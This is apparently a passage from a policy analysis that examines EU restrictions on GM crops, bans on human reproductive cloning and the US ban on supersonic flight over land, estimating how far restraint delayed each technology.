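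EU law required official approval for every GM crop from 1990, before any were on sale. Governments could therefore stop the technology by withholding their votes. They approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. No law imposed this moratorium, but in June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Research also declined. Ichim cites a 76% fall in notifications of new field trials between 1998 and 2001.

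The US, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that six countries had banned approved crops without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale. By then the EU had adopted its labelling rules and resumed approvals, almost all of them for imports. The complaint may have hastened these changes, but neither it nor the ruling led European farmers to plant GM crops much more widely.

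### Deadlocked votes and national bans

Approval begins with a safety assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* explains that even after a favourable assessment, a qualified majority of member states must still vote for the crop. That means at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Rejection needs the same majority. Four states with just over 35% of the population can therefore block approval, and a similar group can block rejection. An abstention counts against whichever result is proposed.

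After a deadlock, the decision passes to the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has usually authorised imports but hesitated over cultivation. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed letting farmers grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507. That fell short of the qualified majority then needed to reject it, but the Commission still did not approve it. Of the 202 EU approvals that Ichim counts up to 2018, 199 were for food or feed and three were for cultivation.

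A 2015 directive let each government ban cultivation on its own territory without having to prove a safety risk. Nineteen countries prohibited the GM maize MON 810 in all or part of their territory. Guerrero lists nine that did not, along with the Belgian region of Flanders. Of those nine, only Spain and Portugal still grow it. Romanian farmers gave up GM maize in 2015, mainly because of the rules on keeping it separate and traceable, according to USDA's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025) for Romania. Czech and Slovak farmers stopped in 2017.

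Guerrero gives several reasons why planting stays low even in Spain. Most food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label their products, so farmers can sell GM maize only as animal feed, which fetches a lower price than food-grade maize. MON 810 is also obsolete, and seed companies have little reason to keep supplying such a small market. Repealing a national ban would not remove these obstacles.

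### What Europeans told pollsters

The EU's Eurobarometer surveys have asked about GM crops in several ways. Ichim collected the results:

| Attitude measured | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support for developing GM food | 50% (1996), 39% (1999), 42% (2002), 32% (2005), 26% (2010) |
| Worry about "the use of GMOs" in farming, among environmental issues | 30% (2002), 24% (2004), 20% (2007), 19% (2011) |
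| Worry about GM ingredients in food or drinks | 63% (2005), 66% (2010), 27% (2019) |

Ichim concludes that Europeans have become more accepting. The last row is weak evidence for this because the survey question changed. In 2005 and 2010 interviewers asked how worried people were about each risk in turn, but in 2019 respondents picked their main concerns from a list, which lowers the figure for every item. The ranking of GM ingredients hardly changed, from seventh of 14 risks in 2005 to sixth of 17 in 2010 and eighth of 15 in 2019. Support for developing GM food fell by almost half between 1996 and 2010.

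Opinion also depended on the kind of modification. In the 2010 survey, 33% supported apples with genes from other species, but 55% supported apples modified only with genes from apples or close relatives. The law the EU adopted in 2026 drew a similar distinction.

In the 1996 poll, half of respondents supported GM food. A forecaster who relied on that poll would have had little warning of the moratorium two years later.

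### Permitted imports

European livestock eat GM crops in large quantities. Spain alone imports nearly six million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, and Guerrero estimates that non-GM soybean meal makes up barely 2% of the country's sales. At a typical yield of three tonnes per hectare, growing those imports takes about two million hectares abroad, nearly 30 times the area planted with GM crops in the whole EU.

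Labelling rules help explain the contrast. Food and feed made from GM crops must carry a label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need none. Shoppers therefore see almost no GM labels, and livestock farmers keep their cheap protein feed. The ban on planting did not raise the price of meat, as a ban on imports would have. Other countries also approve imports more readily than cultivation. *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology* (De Grazia, Rada and Graff) found that 74% of approvals worldwide are for imports.

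Imports did meet some resistance. American maize exports to Spain collapsed after 1998 because American farmers were planting varieties that the EU had not yet approved. Traders turned to other suppliers, including Ukraine and Brazil. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues put the average time for an EU import approval at four years, compared with one or two years for a cultivation approval in most other countries. The trade has since recovered, and Guerrero expected American maize exports to Spain to exceed two million tonnes in 2024/25.

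Research also moved. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the US, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. By 2018 researchers were notifying EU authorities of only about ten new field trials a year. Europe's refusal shifted the work elsewhere but did little to slow it worldwide. This kind of relocation is called leakage, and it would also occur if AI developers left a country that restricted them.

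### The cost of refusal

Global averages give a rough estimate of the cost to European farmers of not planting more GM maize. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* cites a worldwide gain in farm income of $18.95 billion in 2018, or about $99 per hectare of GM crops. At that average, European farmers would have earned around $350 million more a year if they had adopted GM maize at Spain's rate, and $920 million more at the American rate. Both sums are well under 1% of the value of EU farm output. The estimate leaves out other crops, including any that companies never developed because they couldn't sell them in Europe.

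*The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments* cites an estimate that the EU could save 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by adopting more GM crops. The estimate assumes that higher European yields would reduce imports, so exporting countries would clear less forest. It depends heavily on how much yields would rise. De Grazia and colleagues quote an average gain of 21% from a review of 147 studies, but gains are larger in developing countries, so European gains would probably be smaller.

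If these estimates are roughly right, most European consumers have lost little that they would notice because of the restrictions. This probably helps explain why the restrictions have lasted so long.

### The case for caution

In 1998 European regulators had only two or three commercial harvests to judge by. Waiting was more informative than usual because farmers elsewhere were growing the crops. Europe's situation therefore fit the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption that a society learns about a technology's dangers by waiting.

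Some concerns have proved reasonable. Teosinte, a wild relative of maize, appeared in Spanish fields in 2014. Testbiotech's *Transgenic maize cultivation in Spain*, from a German group critical of genetic engineering, warns that teosinte can cross with MON 810 and produce vigorous hybrids that make the same insecticide. In north-eastern Spain, where MON 810 covers around 60% of the maize area, Messéan and colleagues could not rule out that the Mediterranean corn borer has become less susceptible to the insecticide. They consider current tests too insensitive to catch resistance early.

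The work for EFSA nevertheless concludes that more than two decades of cultivation have produced no evidence of unexpected environmental harm. Teosinte remains confined to a few areas. The risk that insects will become resistant is a good reason to make farmers plant some ordinary maize nearby, which keeps susceptible insects alive. Nearly all Spanish growers with more than five hectares of MON 810 report doing so. The risk is a weaker reason to prohibit the crop in countries with few corn borers, where hardly anyone would plant it. Most of the restrictions remain, although the original argument for waiting is now much weaker.

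### Influence in Africa

*Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* argues that European attitudes significantly influenced African governments, some of which adopted the European approach to regulation and kept GM crops out. Europe may also have influenced other countries through trade. When Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a famine in 2002, its government cited health risks and the danger to its exports to Europe.

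Europe's example plausibly delayed the adoption of GM crops by some years in some African countries, but the evidence doesn't support a specific estimate. Many African countries also lacked seed companies, biosafety laws and varieties suited to local conditions, so adoption would have been slow even without Europe's example. Several governments have since begun to change course, and *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate* attributes their recent reforms partly to growing evidence about the crops' actual effects. Ghana has introduced a GM cowpea, and the analysts who compiled the 2025 world figures expect Africa and China to supply much of the future growth.

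### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM rules also covered plants made with such methods. The European Commission proposed a separate law for them in 2023, and the EU adopted it as Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July 2026, but the old rules continue to apply until 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. The Commission still has to write the detailed procedures.

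Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), from the British agriculture ministry, describes two categories of plants made with the new techniques. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Developers will only need to have this status verified, although organic farmers still may not use the plants. Category 2 covers all the others, which stay under the GM rules, with some modifications.

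The change barely helps the crops that Europe refused in the 1990s. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as MON 810, remain under the old law. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides are also excluded from category 1, at the European Parliament's request. Most American maize and soybean fields are planted with crops that have at least one of these traits.

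### Lag, shortfall and share due to restraint

The moratorium began in October 1998, about two and a half years after the first large American plantings in spring 1996 and 15 years after scientists produced the first GM plants in 1983. The shorter lag was possible because a 1990 law already required approval for GM crops, so opponents did not have to pass a new one. Forecasters shouldn't expect the same speed for a technology that people can sell without permission.

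GM varieties cover about 0.7% of the EU's maize area, which is about 98% below Spain's 2018 share and 99% below the American share. The moratorium lasted five and a half years, but restraint on planting has continued for 28 years. This restraint extends little beyond the EU's own fields. If European farmers had adopted GM maize as fully as American farmers, the world's GM crop area would be only about 4% larger.

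Restraint explains most of the European shortfall. If unrestricted European farmers would have stopped at Spain's 35%, restraint explains about 80% of the shortfall from the American 92%, on the logarithmic measure used for nuclear power, and differences in pests and farming explain the rest. If farmers would have reached the 68% that Romanian soybean growers did, restraint explains about 94%. Even the 80% estimate may be too low, because restraint also limited Spanish farmers to one ageing variety that food manufacturers won't buy.

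In both figures, restraint includes manufacturers' and retailers' avoidance of GM ingredients, because it is a response to public opposition. National bans alone would explain less, since seven of the nine countries without a ban also grow no GM crops.

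## Human reproductive cloning: early bans on a technology with little demand

On 23 February 1997 news leaked that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. Within days politicians were trying to ban the same procedure in humans, which nobody had attempted. Nearly 30 years later, *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) reports that there is still no scientific evidence that anyone has cloned a person. The bans are only part of the reason, because cloning primates turned out to be very difficult and few people seem to want a cloned child.

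### How scientists made Dolly

The Roslin team used somatic cell nuclear transfer. They took an egg from one sheep, removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, and fused the egg with a body cell from the sheep they wanted to copy. A jolt of electricity made the egg divide as a fertilised egg would, and they placed the embryo in a surrogate mother. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Cloning of Dolly the Sheep, 1996*.

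Most cloning attempts fail because the DNA comes from a specialised cell and carries chemical marks that keep many genes switched off. The egg must reset these marks for the embryo to develop normally, and the resetting often goes wrong.

Reproductive cloning is meant to produce a baby. Research cloning starts the same way, but scientists take stem cells from the embryo after five or six days and never place it in a womb.

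### The first restrictions

President Clinton asked a bioethics commission to review cloning on 24 February 1997, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998). On 4 March, nine days after the leak, Clinton's *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning. Congress and the administration had already restricted federal money for creating human embryos for research, but Seachrist reported in BioWorld that these limits did not explicitly cover embryos intended for implantation and did not apply to every agency. Clinton also asked private companies to observe the ban voluntarily.

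Several governments had acted before Dolly. The Australian state of Victoria banned human cloning in 1984, according to Relias Media's *Twinning/cloning laws are more regulated elsewhere*, and Germany followed in 1990. In Britain, the fertility regulator soon announced that cloning required a licence under existing law and that it would not issue one for treatment. According to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*, an anti-cloning group later argued in court that the law did not cover the technique. Denmark passed a law in 1997, Finland in 1999, Australia in 2002, and Canada and France in 2004.

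The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened a treaty banning human cloning for signature on 12 January 1998. The treaty took effect on 1 March 2001, but only in countries that had ratified it. By November 2025, 24 countries had done so, according to the Council's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). France signed on the first day but has never ratified the treaty. Germany and the UK have not signed it, although both restrict cloning domestically.

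A worldwide treaty failed because governments disagreed about research cloning. France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding ban on reproductive cloning in 2001, and four years of dispute followed (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). Some governments feared that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly approve research cloning, and others would not accept a ban that covered research. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Assembly asked countries to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, which lets each government decide what the prohibition covers. The UK voted against the declaration and said British research would continue, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human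 cloning ban*.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, tried again from 2008. Its working group recommended a binding treaty, withdrew the recommendation a year later, and then renewed it. Member states dropped the matter in 2011. By then Germany was among the countries that opposed reopening the question. Support for a ban had grown by 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress.

### How many countries prohibit it

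More than 50 countries had banned attempts to create human clones by 2007, according to a UN University report covered in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. That was about a quarter of the world's countries. An undated list in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46.

Both figures leave out some countries that restrict cloning by means other than statute. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed 30 countries and warned that the seven without national legislation were not necessarily unregulated. China, for example, relied on ministerial regulations at the time.

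The US has no federal statute against cloning. Members of Congress from both parties began introducing bills in early March 1997, after Dolly, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The Food and Drug Administration still stopped work at a West Virginia laboratory run by Clonaid, a company that the Raëlians, a religious group, had founded to clone people.

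### Success rates in monkeys

Monkeys are the best available guide to how well cloning would work in humans. In January 2018, a Chinese team announced the first two monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly the sheep. The table combines results from *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018), *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

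| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, fetal cells, 2018 | about 80 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, young adult's cells, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaques, same method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1, died within a day |
| Rhesus macaques, new method, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

If cloning worked as well in humans as it did in the 2019 experiment, one birth would take 65 embryos and 13 surrogate mothers, about three of whom would become pregnant. At the much lower success rate of the first rhesus result, 96 women could go through the procedure without producing a child that survived its first day.

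In the new method, Liao and colleagues replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta by putting the embryo's inner cells inside the outer layer of a normally fertilised one. The resulting monkey was healthy and more than two years old when they wrote. One birth is too few to estimate a success rate. Using the method in humans would destroy a fertilised embryo at each attempt, which many opponents of cloning would also reject.

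Defective placentas endanger the fetus throughout pregnancy. Among monkey fetuses that died before birth, half of the clones had died by about day 60, while half of those from ordinary fertilisation had died by about day 130. The placentas of clones carried to term had grown abnormally and hardened in places. Women carrying clones would therefore face frequent miscarriages, some late in pregnancy. Langlois found that supporters and opponents of human cloning mostly agreed that attempting it would be unethical while it was so unsafe for mother and child.

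These rates could improve. Only 1–3% of cloned embryos lead to live births in most mammals, but the figure for cattle is 5–20%. Companies already sell cloned pets, livestock and polo ponies. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* describes how one such company placed 11 embryos in 11 mares and researchers then tested two clones. No comparable industry has had the chance to improve the technique in humans, so restraint may have caused some of the technical difficulty.

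### The people who said they would try

The law did not deter everyone. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) lists several people who announced plans to clone a human in the years after Dolly. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started pregnancies but never reported a birth. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas after losing its American laboratory and claimed its first cloned baby in December 2002. By 2004 it claimed 14, but it never allowed independent tests. *Attempts at reproductive cloning ongoing* (First Things, 2006) reports that Zavos also said he had transferred cloned embryos into several women without establishing a pregnancy.

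Early attempts to clone a human probably failed for technical reasons. Scientists working openly at the time could not keep a cloned human embryo alive for even a week. The South Korean researcher Hwang Woo Suk reported in 2004 that he had done it, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon succeeded in 2013, after experiments with more than 15,000 monkey eggs. Until then, the bans applied to something nobody knew how to do.

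This explanation has been weaker since 2013. Greely called it "a real mystery" that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to make a cloned baby in the following seven years, or even announced the intention. Many countries had never prohibited it, and there were still bereaved parents, egocentric billionaires and ambitious young scientists who might have tried.

### Weak demand and professional norms

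Most infertile couples have better options, such as fertilising an egg in the laboratory, injecting a single sperm into it, or using donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would mainly be useful to people who have no usable eggs or sperm and insist on a genetic link to the child, or who want a copy of a particular person. Even they would have to accept odds like those in the table.

The size of this group is unknown, and one forecaster greatly overestimated how soon it would matter. In 2007 Brendan Tobin, who co-wrote the UN University report, told IPS that human clones were "absolutely inevitable" and would probably exist soon. He thought the tens of millions of infertile couples might welcome them. Still, the small market for cloned pets shows that some people will pay for a genetic copy, so demand for human clones might grow if the procedure became safe.

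Professional norms probably deter human reproductive cloning even where the law has gaps. Very few laboratories can clone a primate, and those that can depend on grants, journals and the cooperation of other scientists. National science academies urged the UN to ban reproductive cloning but opposed a ban on research, according to The Scientist's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. After Zavos publicised further attempts in 2009, a biologist quoted in First Things' *Sound and ethical fury against human cloning signifying nothing* (2009) accused him of violating a "universally-accepted ban" and of avoiding peer review. A scientist who cloned a child could expect similar treatment, which removes much of the professional reward for being first.

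The effects of norms and weak demand are hard to separate here. Scientists disapprove of cloning partly because it is dangerous and offers patients little, and they might tolerate a safe version that many patients wanted.

### Research cloning continued

In Pattinson and Caulfield's survey of 30 countries, only reproductive cloning met with general disapproval. Seventeen of the countries prohibited research cloning, and up to 13 may have allowed it. Belgium's 2003 law banned reproductive cloning but permitted research cloning.

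Scientists in permissive places therefore kept improving the steps that both kinds of cloning share. Mitalipov's team made stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007 and from cloned human embryos in 2013, and repeated the result with cells from adult humans a year later. Other laboratories quickly reproduced the work. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy, but his team published the method, which gave anyone who wanted to try a much better starting point than Clonaid had in 2002.

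Much of the interest in research cloning then faded without a ban. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells resembling embryonic stem cells, and a year later he and James Thomson separately did the same with human cells. The technique needs no eggs or embryos and is far simpler than cloning. A forecaster who saw only the decline in interest could easily have attributed it to opponents of cloning.

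### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Gene editing of embryos shows how one laboratory can break a similar norm. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine forbids deliberate changes to the genes of a person's descendants, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998* records. China was not a party to the convention. Scientists described how to use CRISPR to edit genes in June 2012. In late November 2018, the world learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos and that two babies had been born from them. A third was born some months later.

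At the end of 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Greely thought the sentence might discourage some imitators and teach others to be more careful about where they worked. The punishment came 13 months after the disclosure and could not undo the births. When a technology's danger lies in its first use, a norm that works mainly through punishment may fail even if the authorities catch every offender.

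Most governments had a position on the subject or soon adopted one. A survey reposted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found relevant laws, guidelines or other policies in 96 of 106 countries. These were not all prohibitions, since 23 countries banned laboratory research with edited embryos but 11 explicitly permitted it.

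He had a much easier task than a cloner would. He started with fertilised embryos, which develop far more reliably than clones, and could offer parents a child related to both of them. This suggests that the norm against cloning has held partly because breaking it is difficult. The absence of verified human clones since 2013 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the chance of one were 10% each year, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none in 13 and a half years.

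### Timing, reach and the missing ratio

The United States banned federal funding for human cloning nine days after Dolly's announcement, and the first new criminal prohibitions followed within a year. Victoria had passed its law about 13 years before the announcement. Lawmakers could act this quickly because cloning had no customers and almost no companies to defend it.

The restrictions have lasted nearly 30 years. Greely found that the laws had changed little in two decades. Statutes cover about a quarter of the world's countries, but the professional norm applies much more widely. No birth from a violation has been verified, though Zavos's transfers would count as failed attempts if his account is true.

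Monkey cloning gives a rough upper limit on how much of the delay in human cloning was due to restraint. Few laws restricted it, yet scientists needed 21 years after Dolly's announcement to achieve a live birth. If human cloning was at least as hard, restraint can account for at most the nearly nine years since that birth, or 30% of the time since Dolly's announcement. Counting instead from 2013, when scientists first successfully cloned human embryos, raises the limit to about 46%. The true share is probably below 30%, because weak demand also explains some of the delay since the monkey birth. It could be higher if limits on embryo research seriously slowed the science.

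No one can calculate a shortfall ratio for cloning like those for reactors and GM maize, because Tobin's forecast gave no number of clones and no country has had a cloning industry to compare against. Even with an expected number, the logarithmic measure would fail because the actual number is zero, which would make the ratio infinite and leave no way to calculate the percentage of the shortfall due to restraint.

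## Supersonic airliners: noise rules, cancelled funding and weak economics

In the 1960s much of the aviation industry expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel. Only 14 stayed in airline service for long. The US banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 and has only recently begun to replace the ban, but such flights stayed legal over the ocean. The North Atlantic market therefore gives some idea of how well these aircraft would have sold without the ban.

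### Forecasts and fleets

Forecasts presented to an airline conference in 1967 put the market at 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978, according to FlightGlobal. The British Aircraft Corporation, one of Concorde's two makers, expected to sell at least 250. *The Supersonic Transport – The Sonic Boom and You*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paper by Powers and Power, gave a potential market of up to 1,200. Boeing made its 747 wide enough to hold two shipping containers side by side because it expected passengers to move to faster aircraft and the 747 to carry freight.

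Sixteen airlines once held options on 74 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France bought any. The makers built 20, including prototypes, and the two airlines flew 14 of them. The Soviet Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights in 1977 and 1978 before Aeroflot withdrew it. The American Boeing 2707 never flew.

### The sonic boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes. The waves merge into two shock waves, one from the nose and one from the tail, which trail behind it in a cone. People on the ground hear a boom, often a double one, as the cone passes over them. The cone follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so everyone under the flight path hears the boom, not just people near the point where the aircraft broke the sound barrier.

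The affected strip is about a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, according to NASA's *Quieting the Boom*, a history of the research. At the 2707's cruising height of 64,000 feet, one flight between New York and Los Angeles would have exposed roughly 5% of the contiguous United States to its boom.

Engineers measure a boom by how far it raises air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Even 2 psf is less than a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the rise is so sudden that it startles people. A larger aircraft could earn more by selling more seats, but heavier aircraft make stronger booms. According to Primack and von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport*, President Kennedy's 1963 proposal called for a 350,000-pound aircraft with a boom below 1.5 psf in cruise. Boeing's later design for the 2707 weighed 750,000 pounds and would have produced about 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf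 while accelerating. Kennedy's proposal had likened 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range.

### The Oklahoma City tests

From February to July 1964, the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms in Oklahoma City. Military jets were scheduled to make eight booms a day and made 1,253 in all. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 adults. The interviewers presented their questions as a general survey about life in the area.

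| Period | Typical boom under the flight path (psf) | More than a little annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 | 37% | over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| Last 7 weeks | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

Borsky attributed the rising annoyance mainly to stronger booms, though residents may also have grown less patient over time. Residents' opinions about the project also affected whether they could accept the booms. By the end, 92% of those who thought supersonic airliners essential and the local booms necessary and harmless could do so, compared with 57% of those with the least favourable views.

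Fewer than 5% of residents complained to the FAA, but 70% did not know where to complain. News 9's *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study* reports 12,389 calls and letters, while Primack and von Hippel report more than 15,000 complainants. Almost 5,000 people filed claims for damage such as broken glass, and the government paid $218,000. More than 40% of residents believed that booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found no significant damage to the test houses.

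The FAA could find the 73% reassuring, but even the final booms were weaker than the 2707's would have been, and none came at night. A national network of supersonic routes could also have put tens of millions of Americans in the other 27%.

### From a citizens' league to Congress

In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman divides the opposition to the supersonic transport (SST) into three phases. Until about 1966 it depended largely on the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg. Then William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, took over with the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he co-founded in March 1967 and ran from home in the evenings. The league had only about 4,000 members, but newspapers widely reprinted his maps of future "bang zones", and his handbook on the boom sold more than 100,000 copies. In 1968 Congress gave the FAA the power to regulate sonic booms. A broader Coalition Against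 the SST led the final phase in 1970 and 1971, when environmentalists allied with conservatives who disliked the subsidy.

President Nixon had commissioned two reviews of the programme in 1969. A panel in the first concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable. The second recommended that the government withdraw its support. Nixon continued the programme anyway, saying he wanted the US to keep its lead in air transport. But his transportation secretary promised that the aircraft would not fly at supersonic speeds over the country.

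In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner, the Senate by only 51 votes to 46. The government had already spent nearly $1 billion on the project. Congress had not forbidden Boeing to build the aircraft, but the company was in financial trouble and did not continue with its own money. NASA doubts that a quieter sonic boom would have saved the project, given its other technical, political and economic problems.

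Britain and France continued with Concorde. Their 1962 agreement to build it had no provision for either country to withdraw, which protected the project from the kind of vote that ended the Boeing 2707.

### The ban and the dispute over New York

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the US without special permission. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026) explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, so the agency restricted speed instead of noise. A 1978 rule also barred airliners flying to or from US airports from creating booms at sea that would reach the shore.

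Concorde could obey these rules by slowing down before it reached the coast, but its engines were also very loud at take-off. In February 1976 the US government allowed British Airways and Air France a 16-month trial at Washington and New York. Flights to Washington began that May. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs Kennedy airport, banned Concorde, and the airlines sued. They won in the lower courts, and in October 1977 the Supreme Court declined to keep the ban in place. Flights to New York began the next month. Local opposition had kept Concorde off its most valuable route for about a year and a half.

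### Demand where supersonic flight was legal

Concorde flew between Europe and New York until 2003. The route was close to an ideal market, because it had many wealthy travellers and was almost entirely over water. Even so, no other airline bought the aircraft, and no manufacturer built a successor.

Concorde used about as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 that carried around four times as many passengers. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost about $8,000, roughly 30 times the cheapest fare. The aircraft lacked the range to cross the Pacific nonstop. Its development cost rose from an estimate of £150–170 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion, only partly because of inflation, and taxpayers paid nearly all of it. British Airways eventually made an operating profit, but ticket sales fell far short of repaying the governments.

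Projections for the 2707 showed similar problems. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for the programme. The government expected to recover its investment only after the 300th sale.

The timing of the cancellations also suggests that cost was a factor. Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, about two months before the FAA issued its ban and well before that year's oil crisis. But the airlines had known for years that a ban was likely, so they may already have stopped counting on overland routes.

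The Atlantic route is only partial evidence of what demand would have been without the ban, because overland routes would have kept each aircraft busier and spread the development cost over more sales. In 1979 and 1980, the American airline Braniff extended Concorde flights from Washington to Dallas at just under the speed of sound. It attracted too few passengers to continue, as travellers had little reason to pay extra for Concorde at subsonic speed.

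### Investment under the ban

The ban on supersonic speed gave companies little incentive to make quieter aircraft, because even an inaudible airliner could not have flown passengers across the US faster than sound. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that the ban limited the potential market and left private developers unsure of the rules they would face. The FAA also failed to settle how quiet a new supersonic airliner would have to be at airports. It proposed limits in 1990, withdrew them in 1994, and proposed new ones in 2020 before turning to international negotiations.

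NASA still funded research on a supersonic airliner until 1999, when it ended the programme because of technical, economic and environmental problems. Gulfstream later predicted sales of up to 400 supersonic business jets but never built one. Aerion, a start-up with a similar plan, closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money.

NASA's *TO36 Hypersonic Study* (2021) found enough demand to support high-speed flights on transoceanic routes alone. If that is right, the overland ban did not keep a profitable airliner off the market. But the study relied on projected passenger numbers, and investors would have to risk billions on a new aircraft before airlines sold any tickets.

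### How the ban is ending

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to set an interim noise standard. The agency published its proposal about seven months late, on 2 July 2026, and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). It plans a second rule on noise at take-off and landing. AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* reports that the agency aims to finish both by mid-2027. Congress was meanwhile considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

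The proposal would allow supersonic flight only if the boom at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 psf. The flights that Boeing planned would still be banned, because the 2707 would have produced about eighteen times that in cruise. Pilots can meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground. This technique, called Mach cutoff, works at up to about 840 miles an hour in the right weather. At that speed, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would spend almost an hour and a half less in cruise than it does today, whereas the 2707 would have saved nearly three hours.

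Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft in February 2025. NASA and the FAA had measured the same effect in Nevada in 1970, three years before the ban, but using the technique routinely requires good weather data and instruments along the whole route. NASA's experimental X-59 instead has a shape that softens the boom to a "thump". AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) shows it on a test flight in March 2026. Under the proposed rule, thumps above 0.11 psf would remain illegal, and the UN's aviation agency does not expect to finish a standard for such aircraft until 2031.

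New airliners will take longer to arrive than the rule. Boom is still developing its passenger aircraft, Overture, and the FAA does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification on the basis of the first rule alone. The public never came to accept sonic booms, although the FAA had once hoped it would. The government is changing the rule because engineers can now keep booms from reaching the ground, and because it again wants the US to lead in supersonic flight.

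### Measuring the restraint

The Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968 and Concorde two months later. Congress ended funding for the 2707 a little over two years after that, and the ban followed about two years later, nearly three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. Opponents had an early advantage because Americans already knew sonic booms from military jets. The Air Force received more than 38,000 claims for boom damage between 1956 and 1968.

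Airlines flew 14 Concordes, about 1% of the 1967 forecast for all supersonic airliners and 6% of the Concorde sales that the British Aircraft Corporation expected. The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land has lasted 53 years. Several other countries also prohibited sonic booms over their territory, but airliners could still fly at supersonic speed over the oceans.

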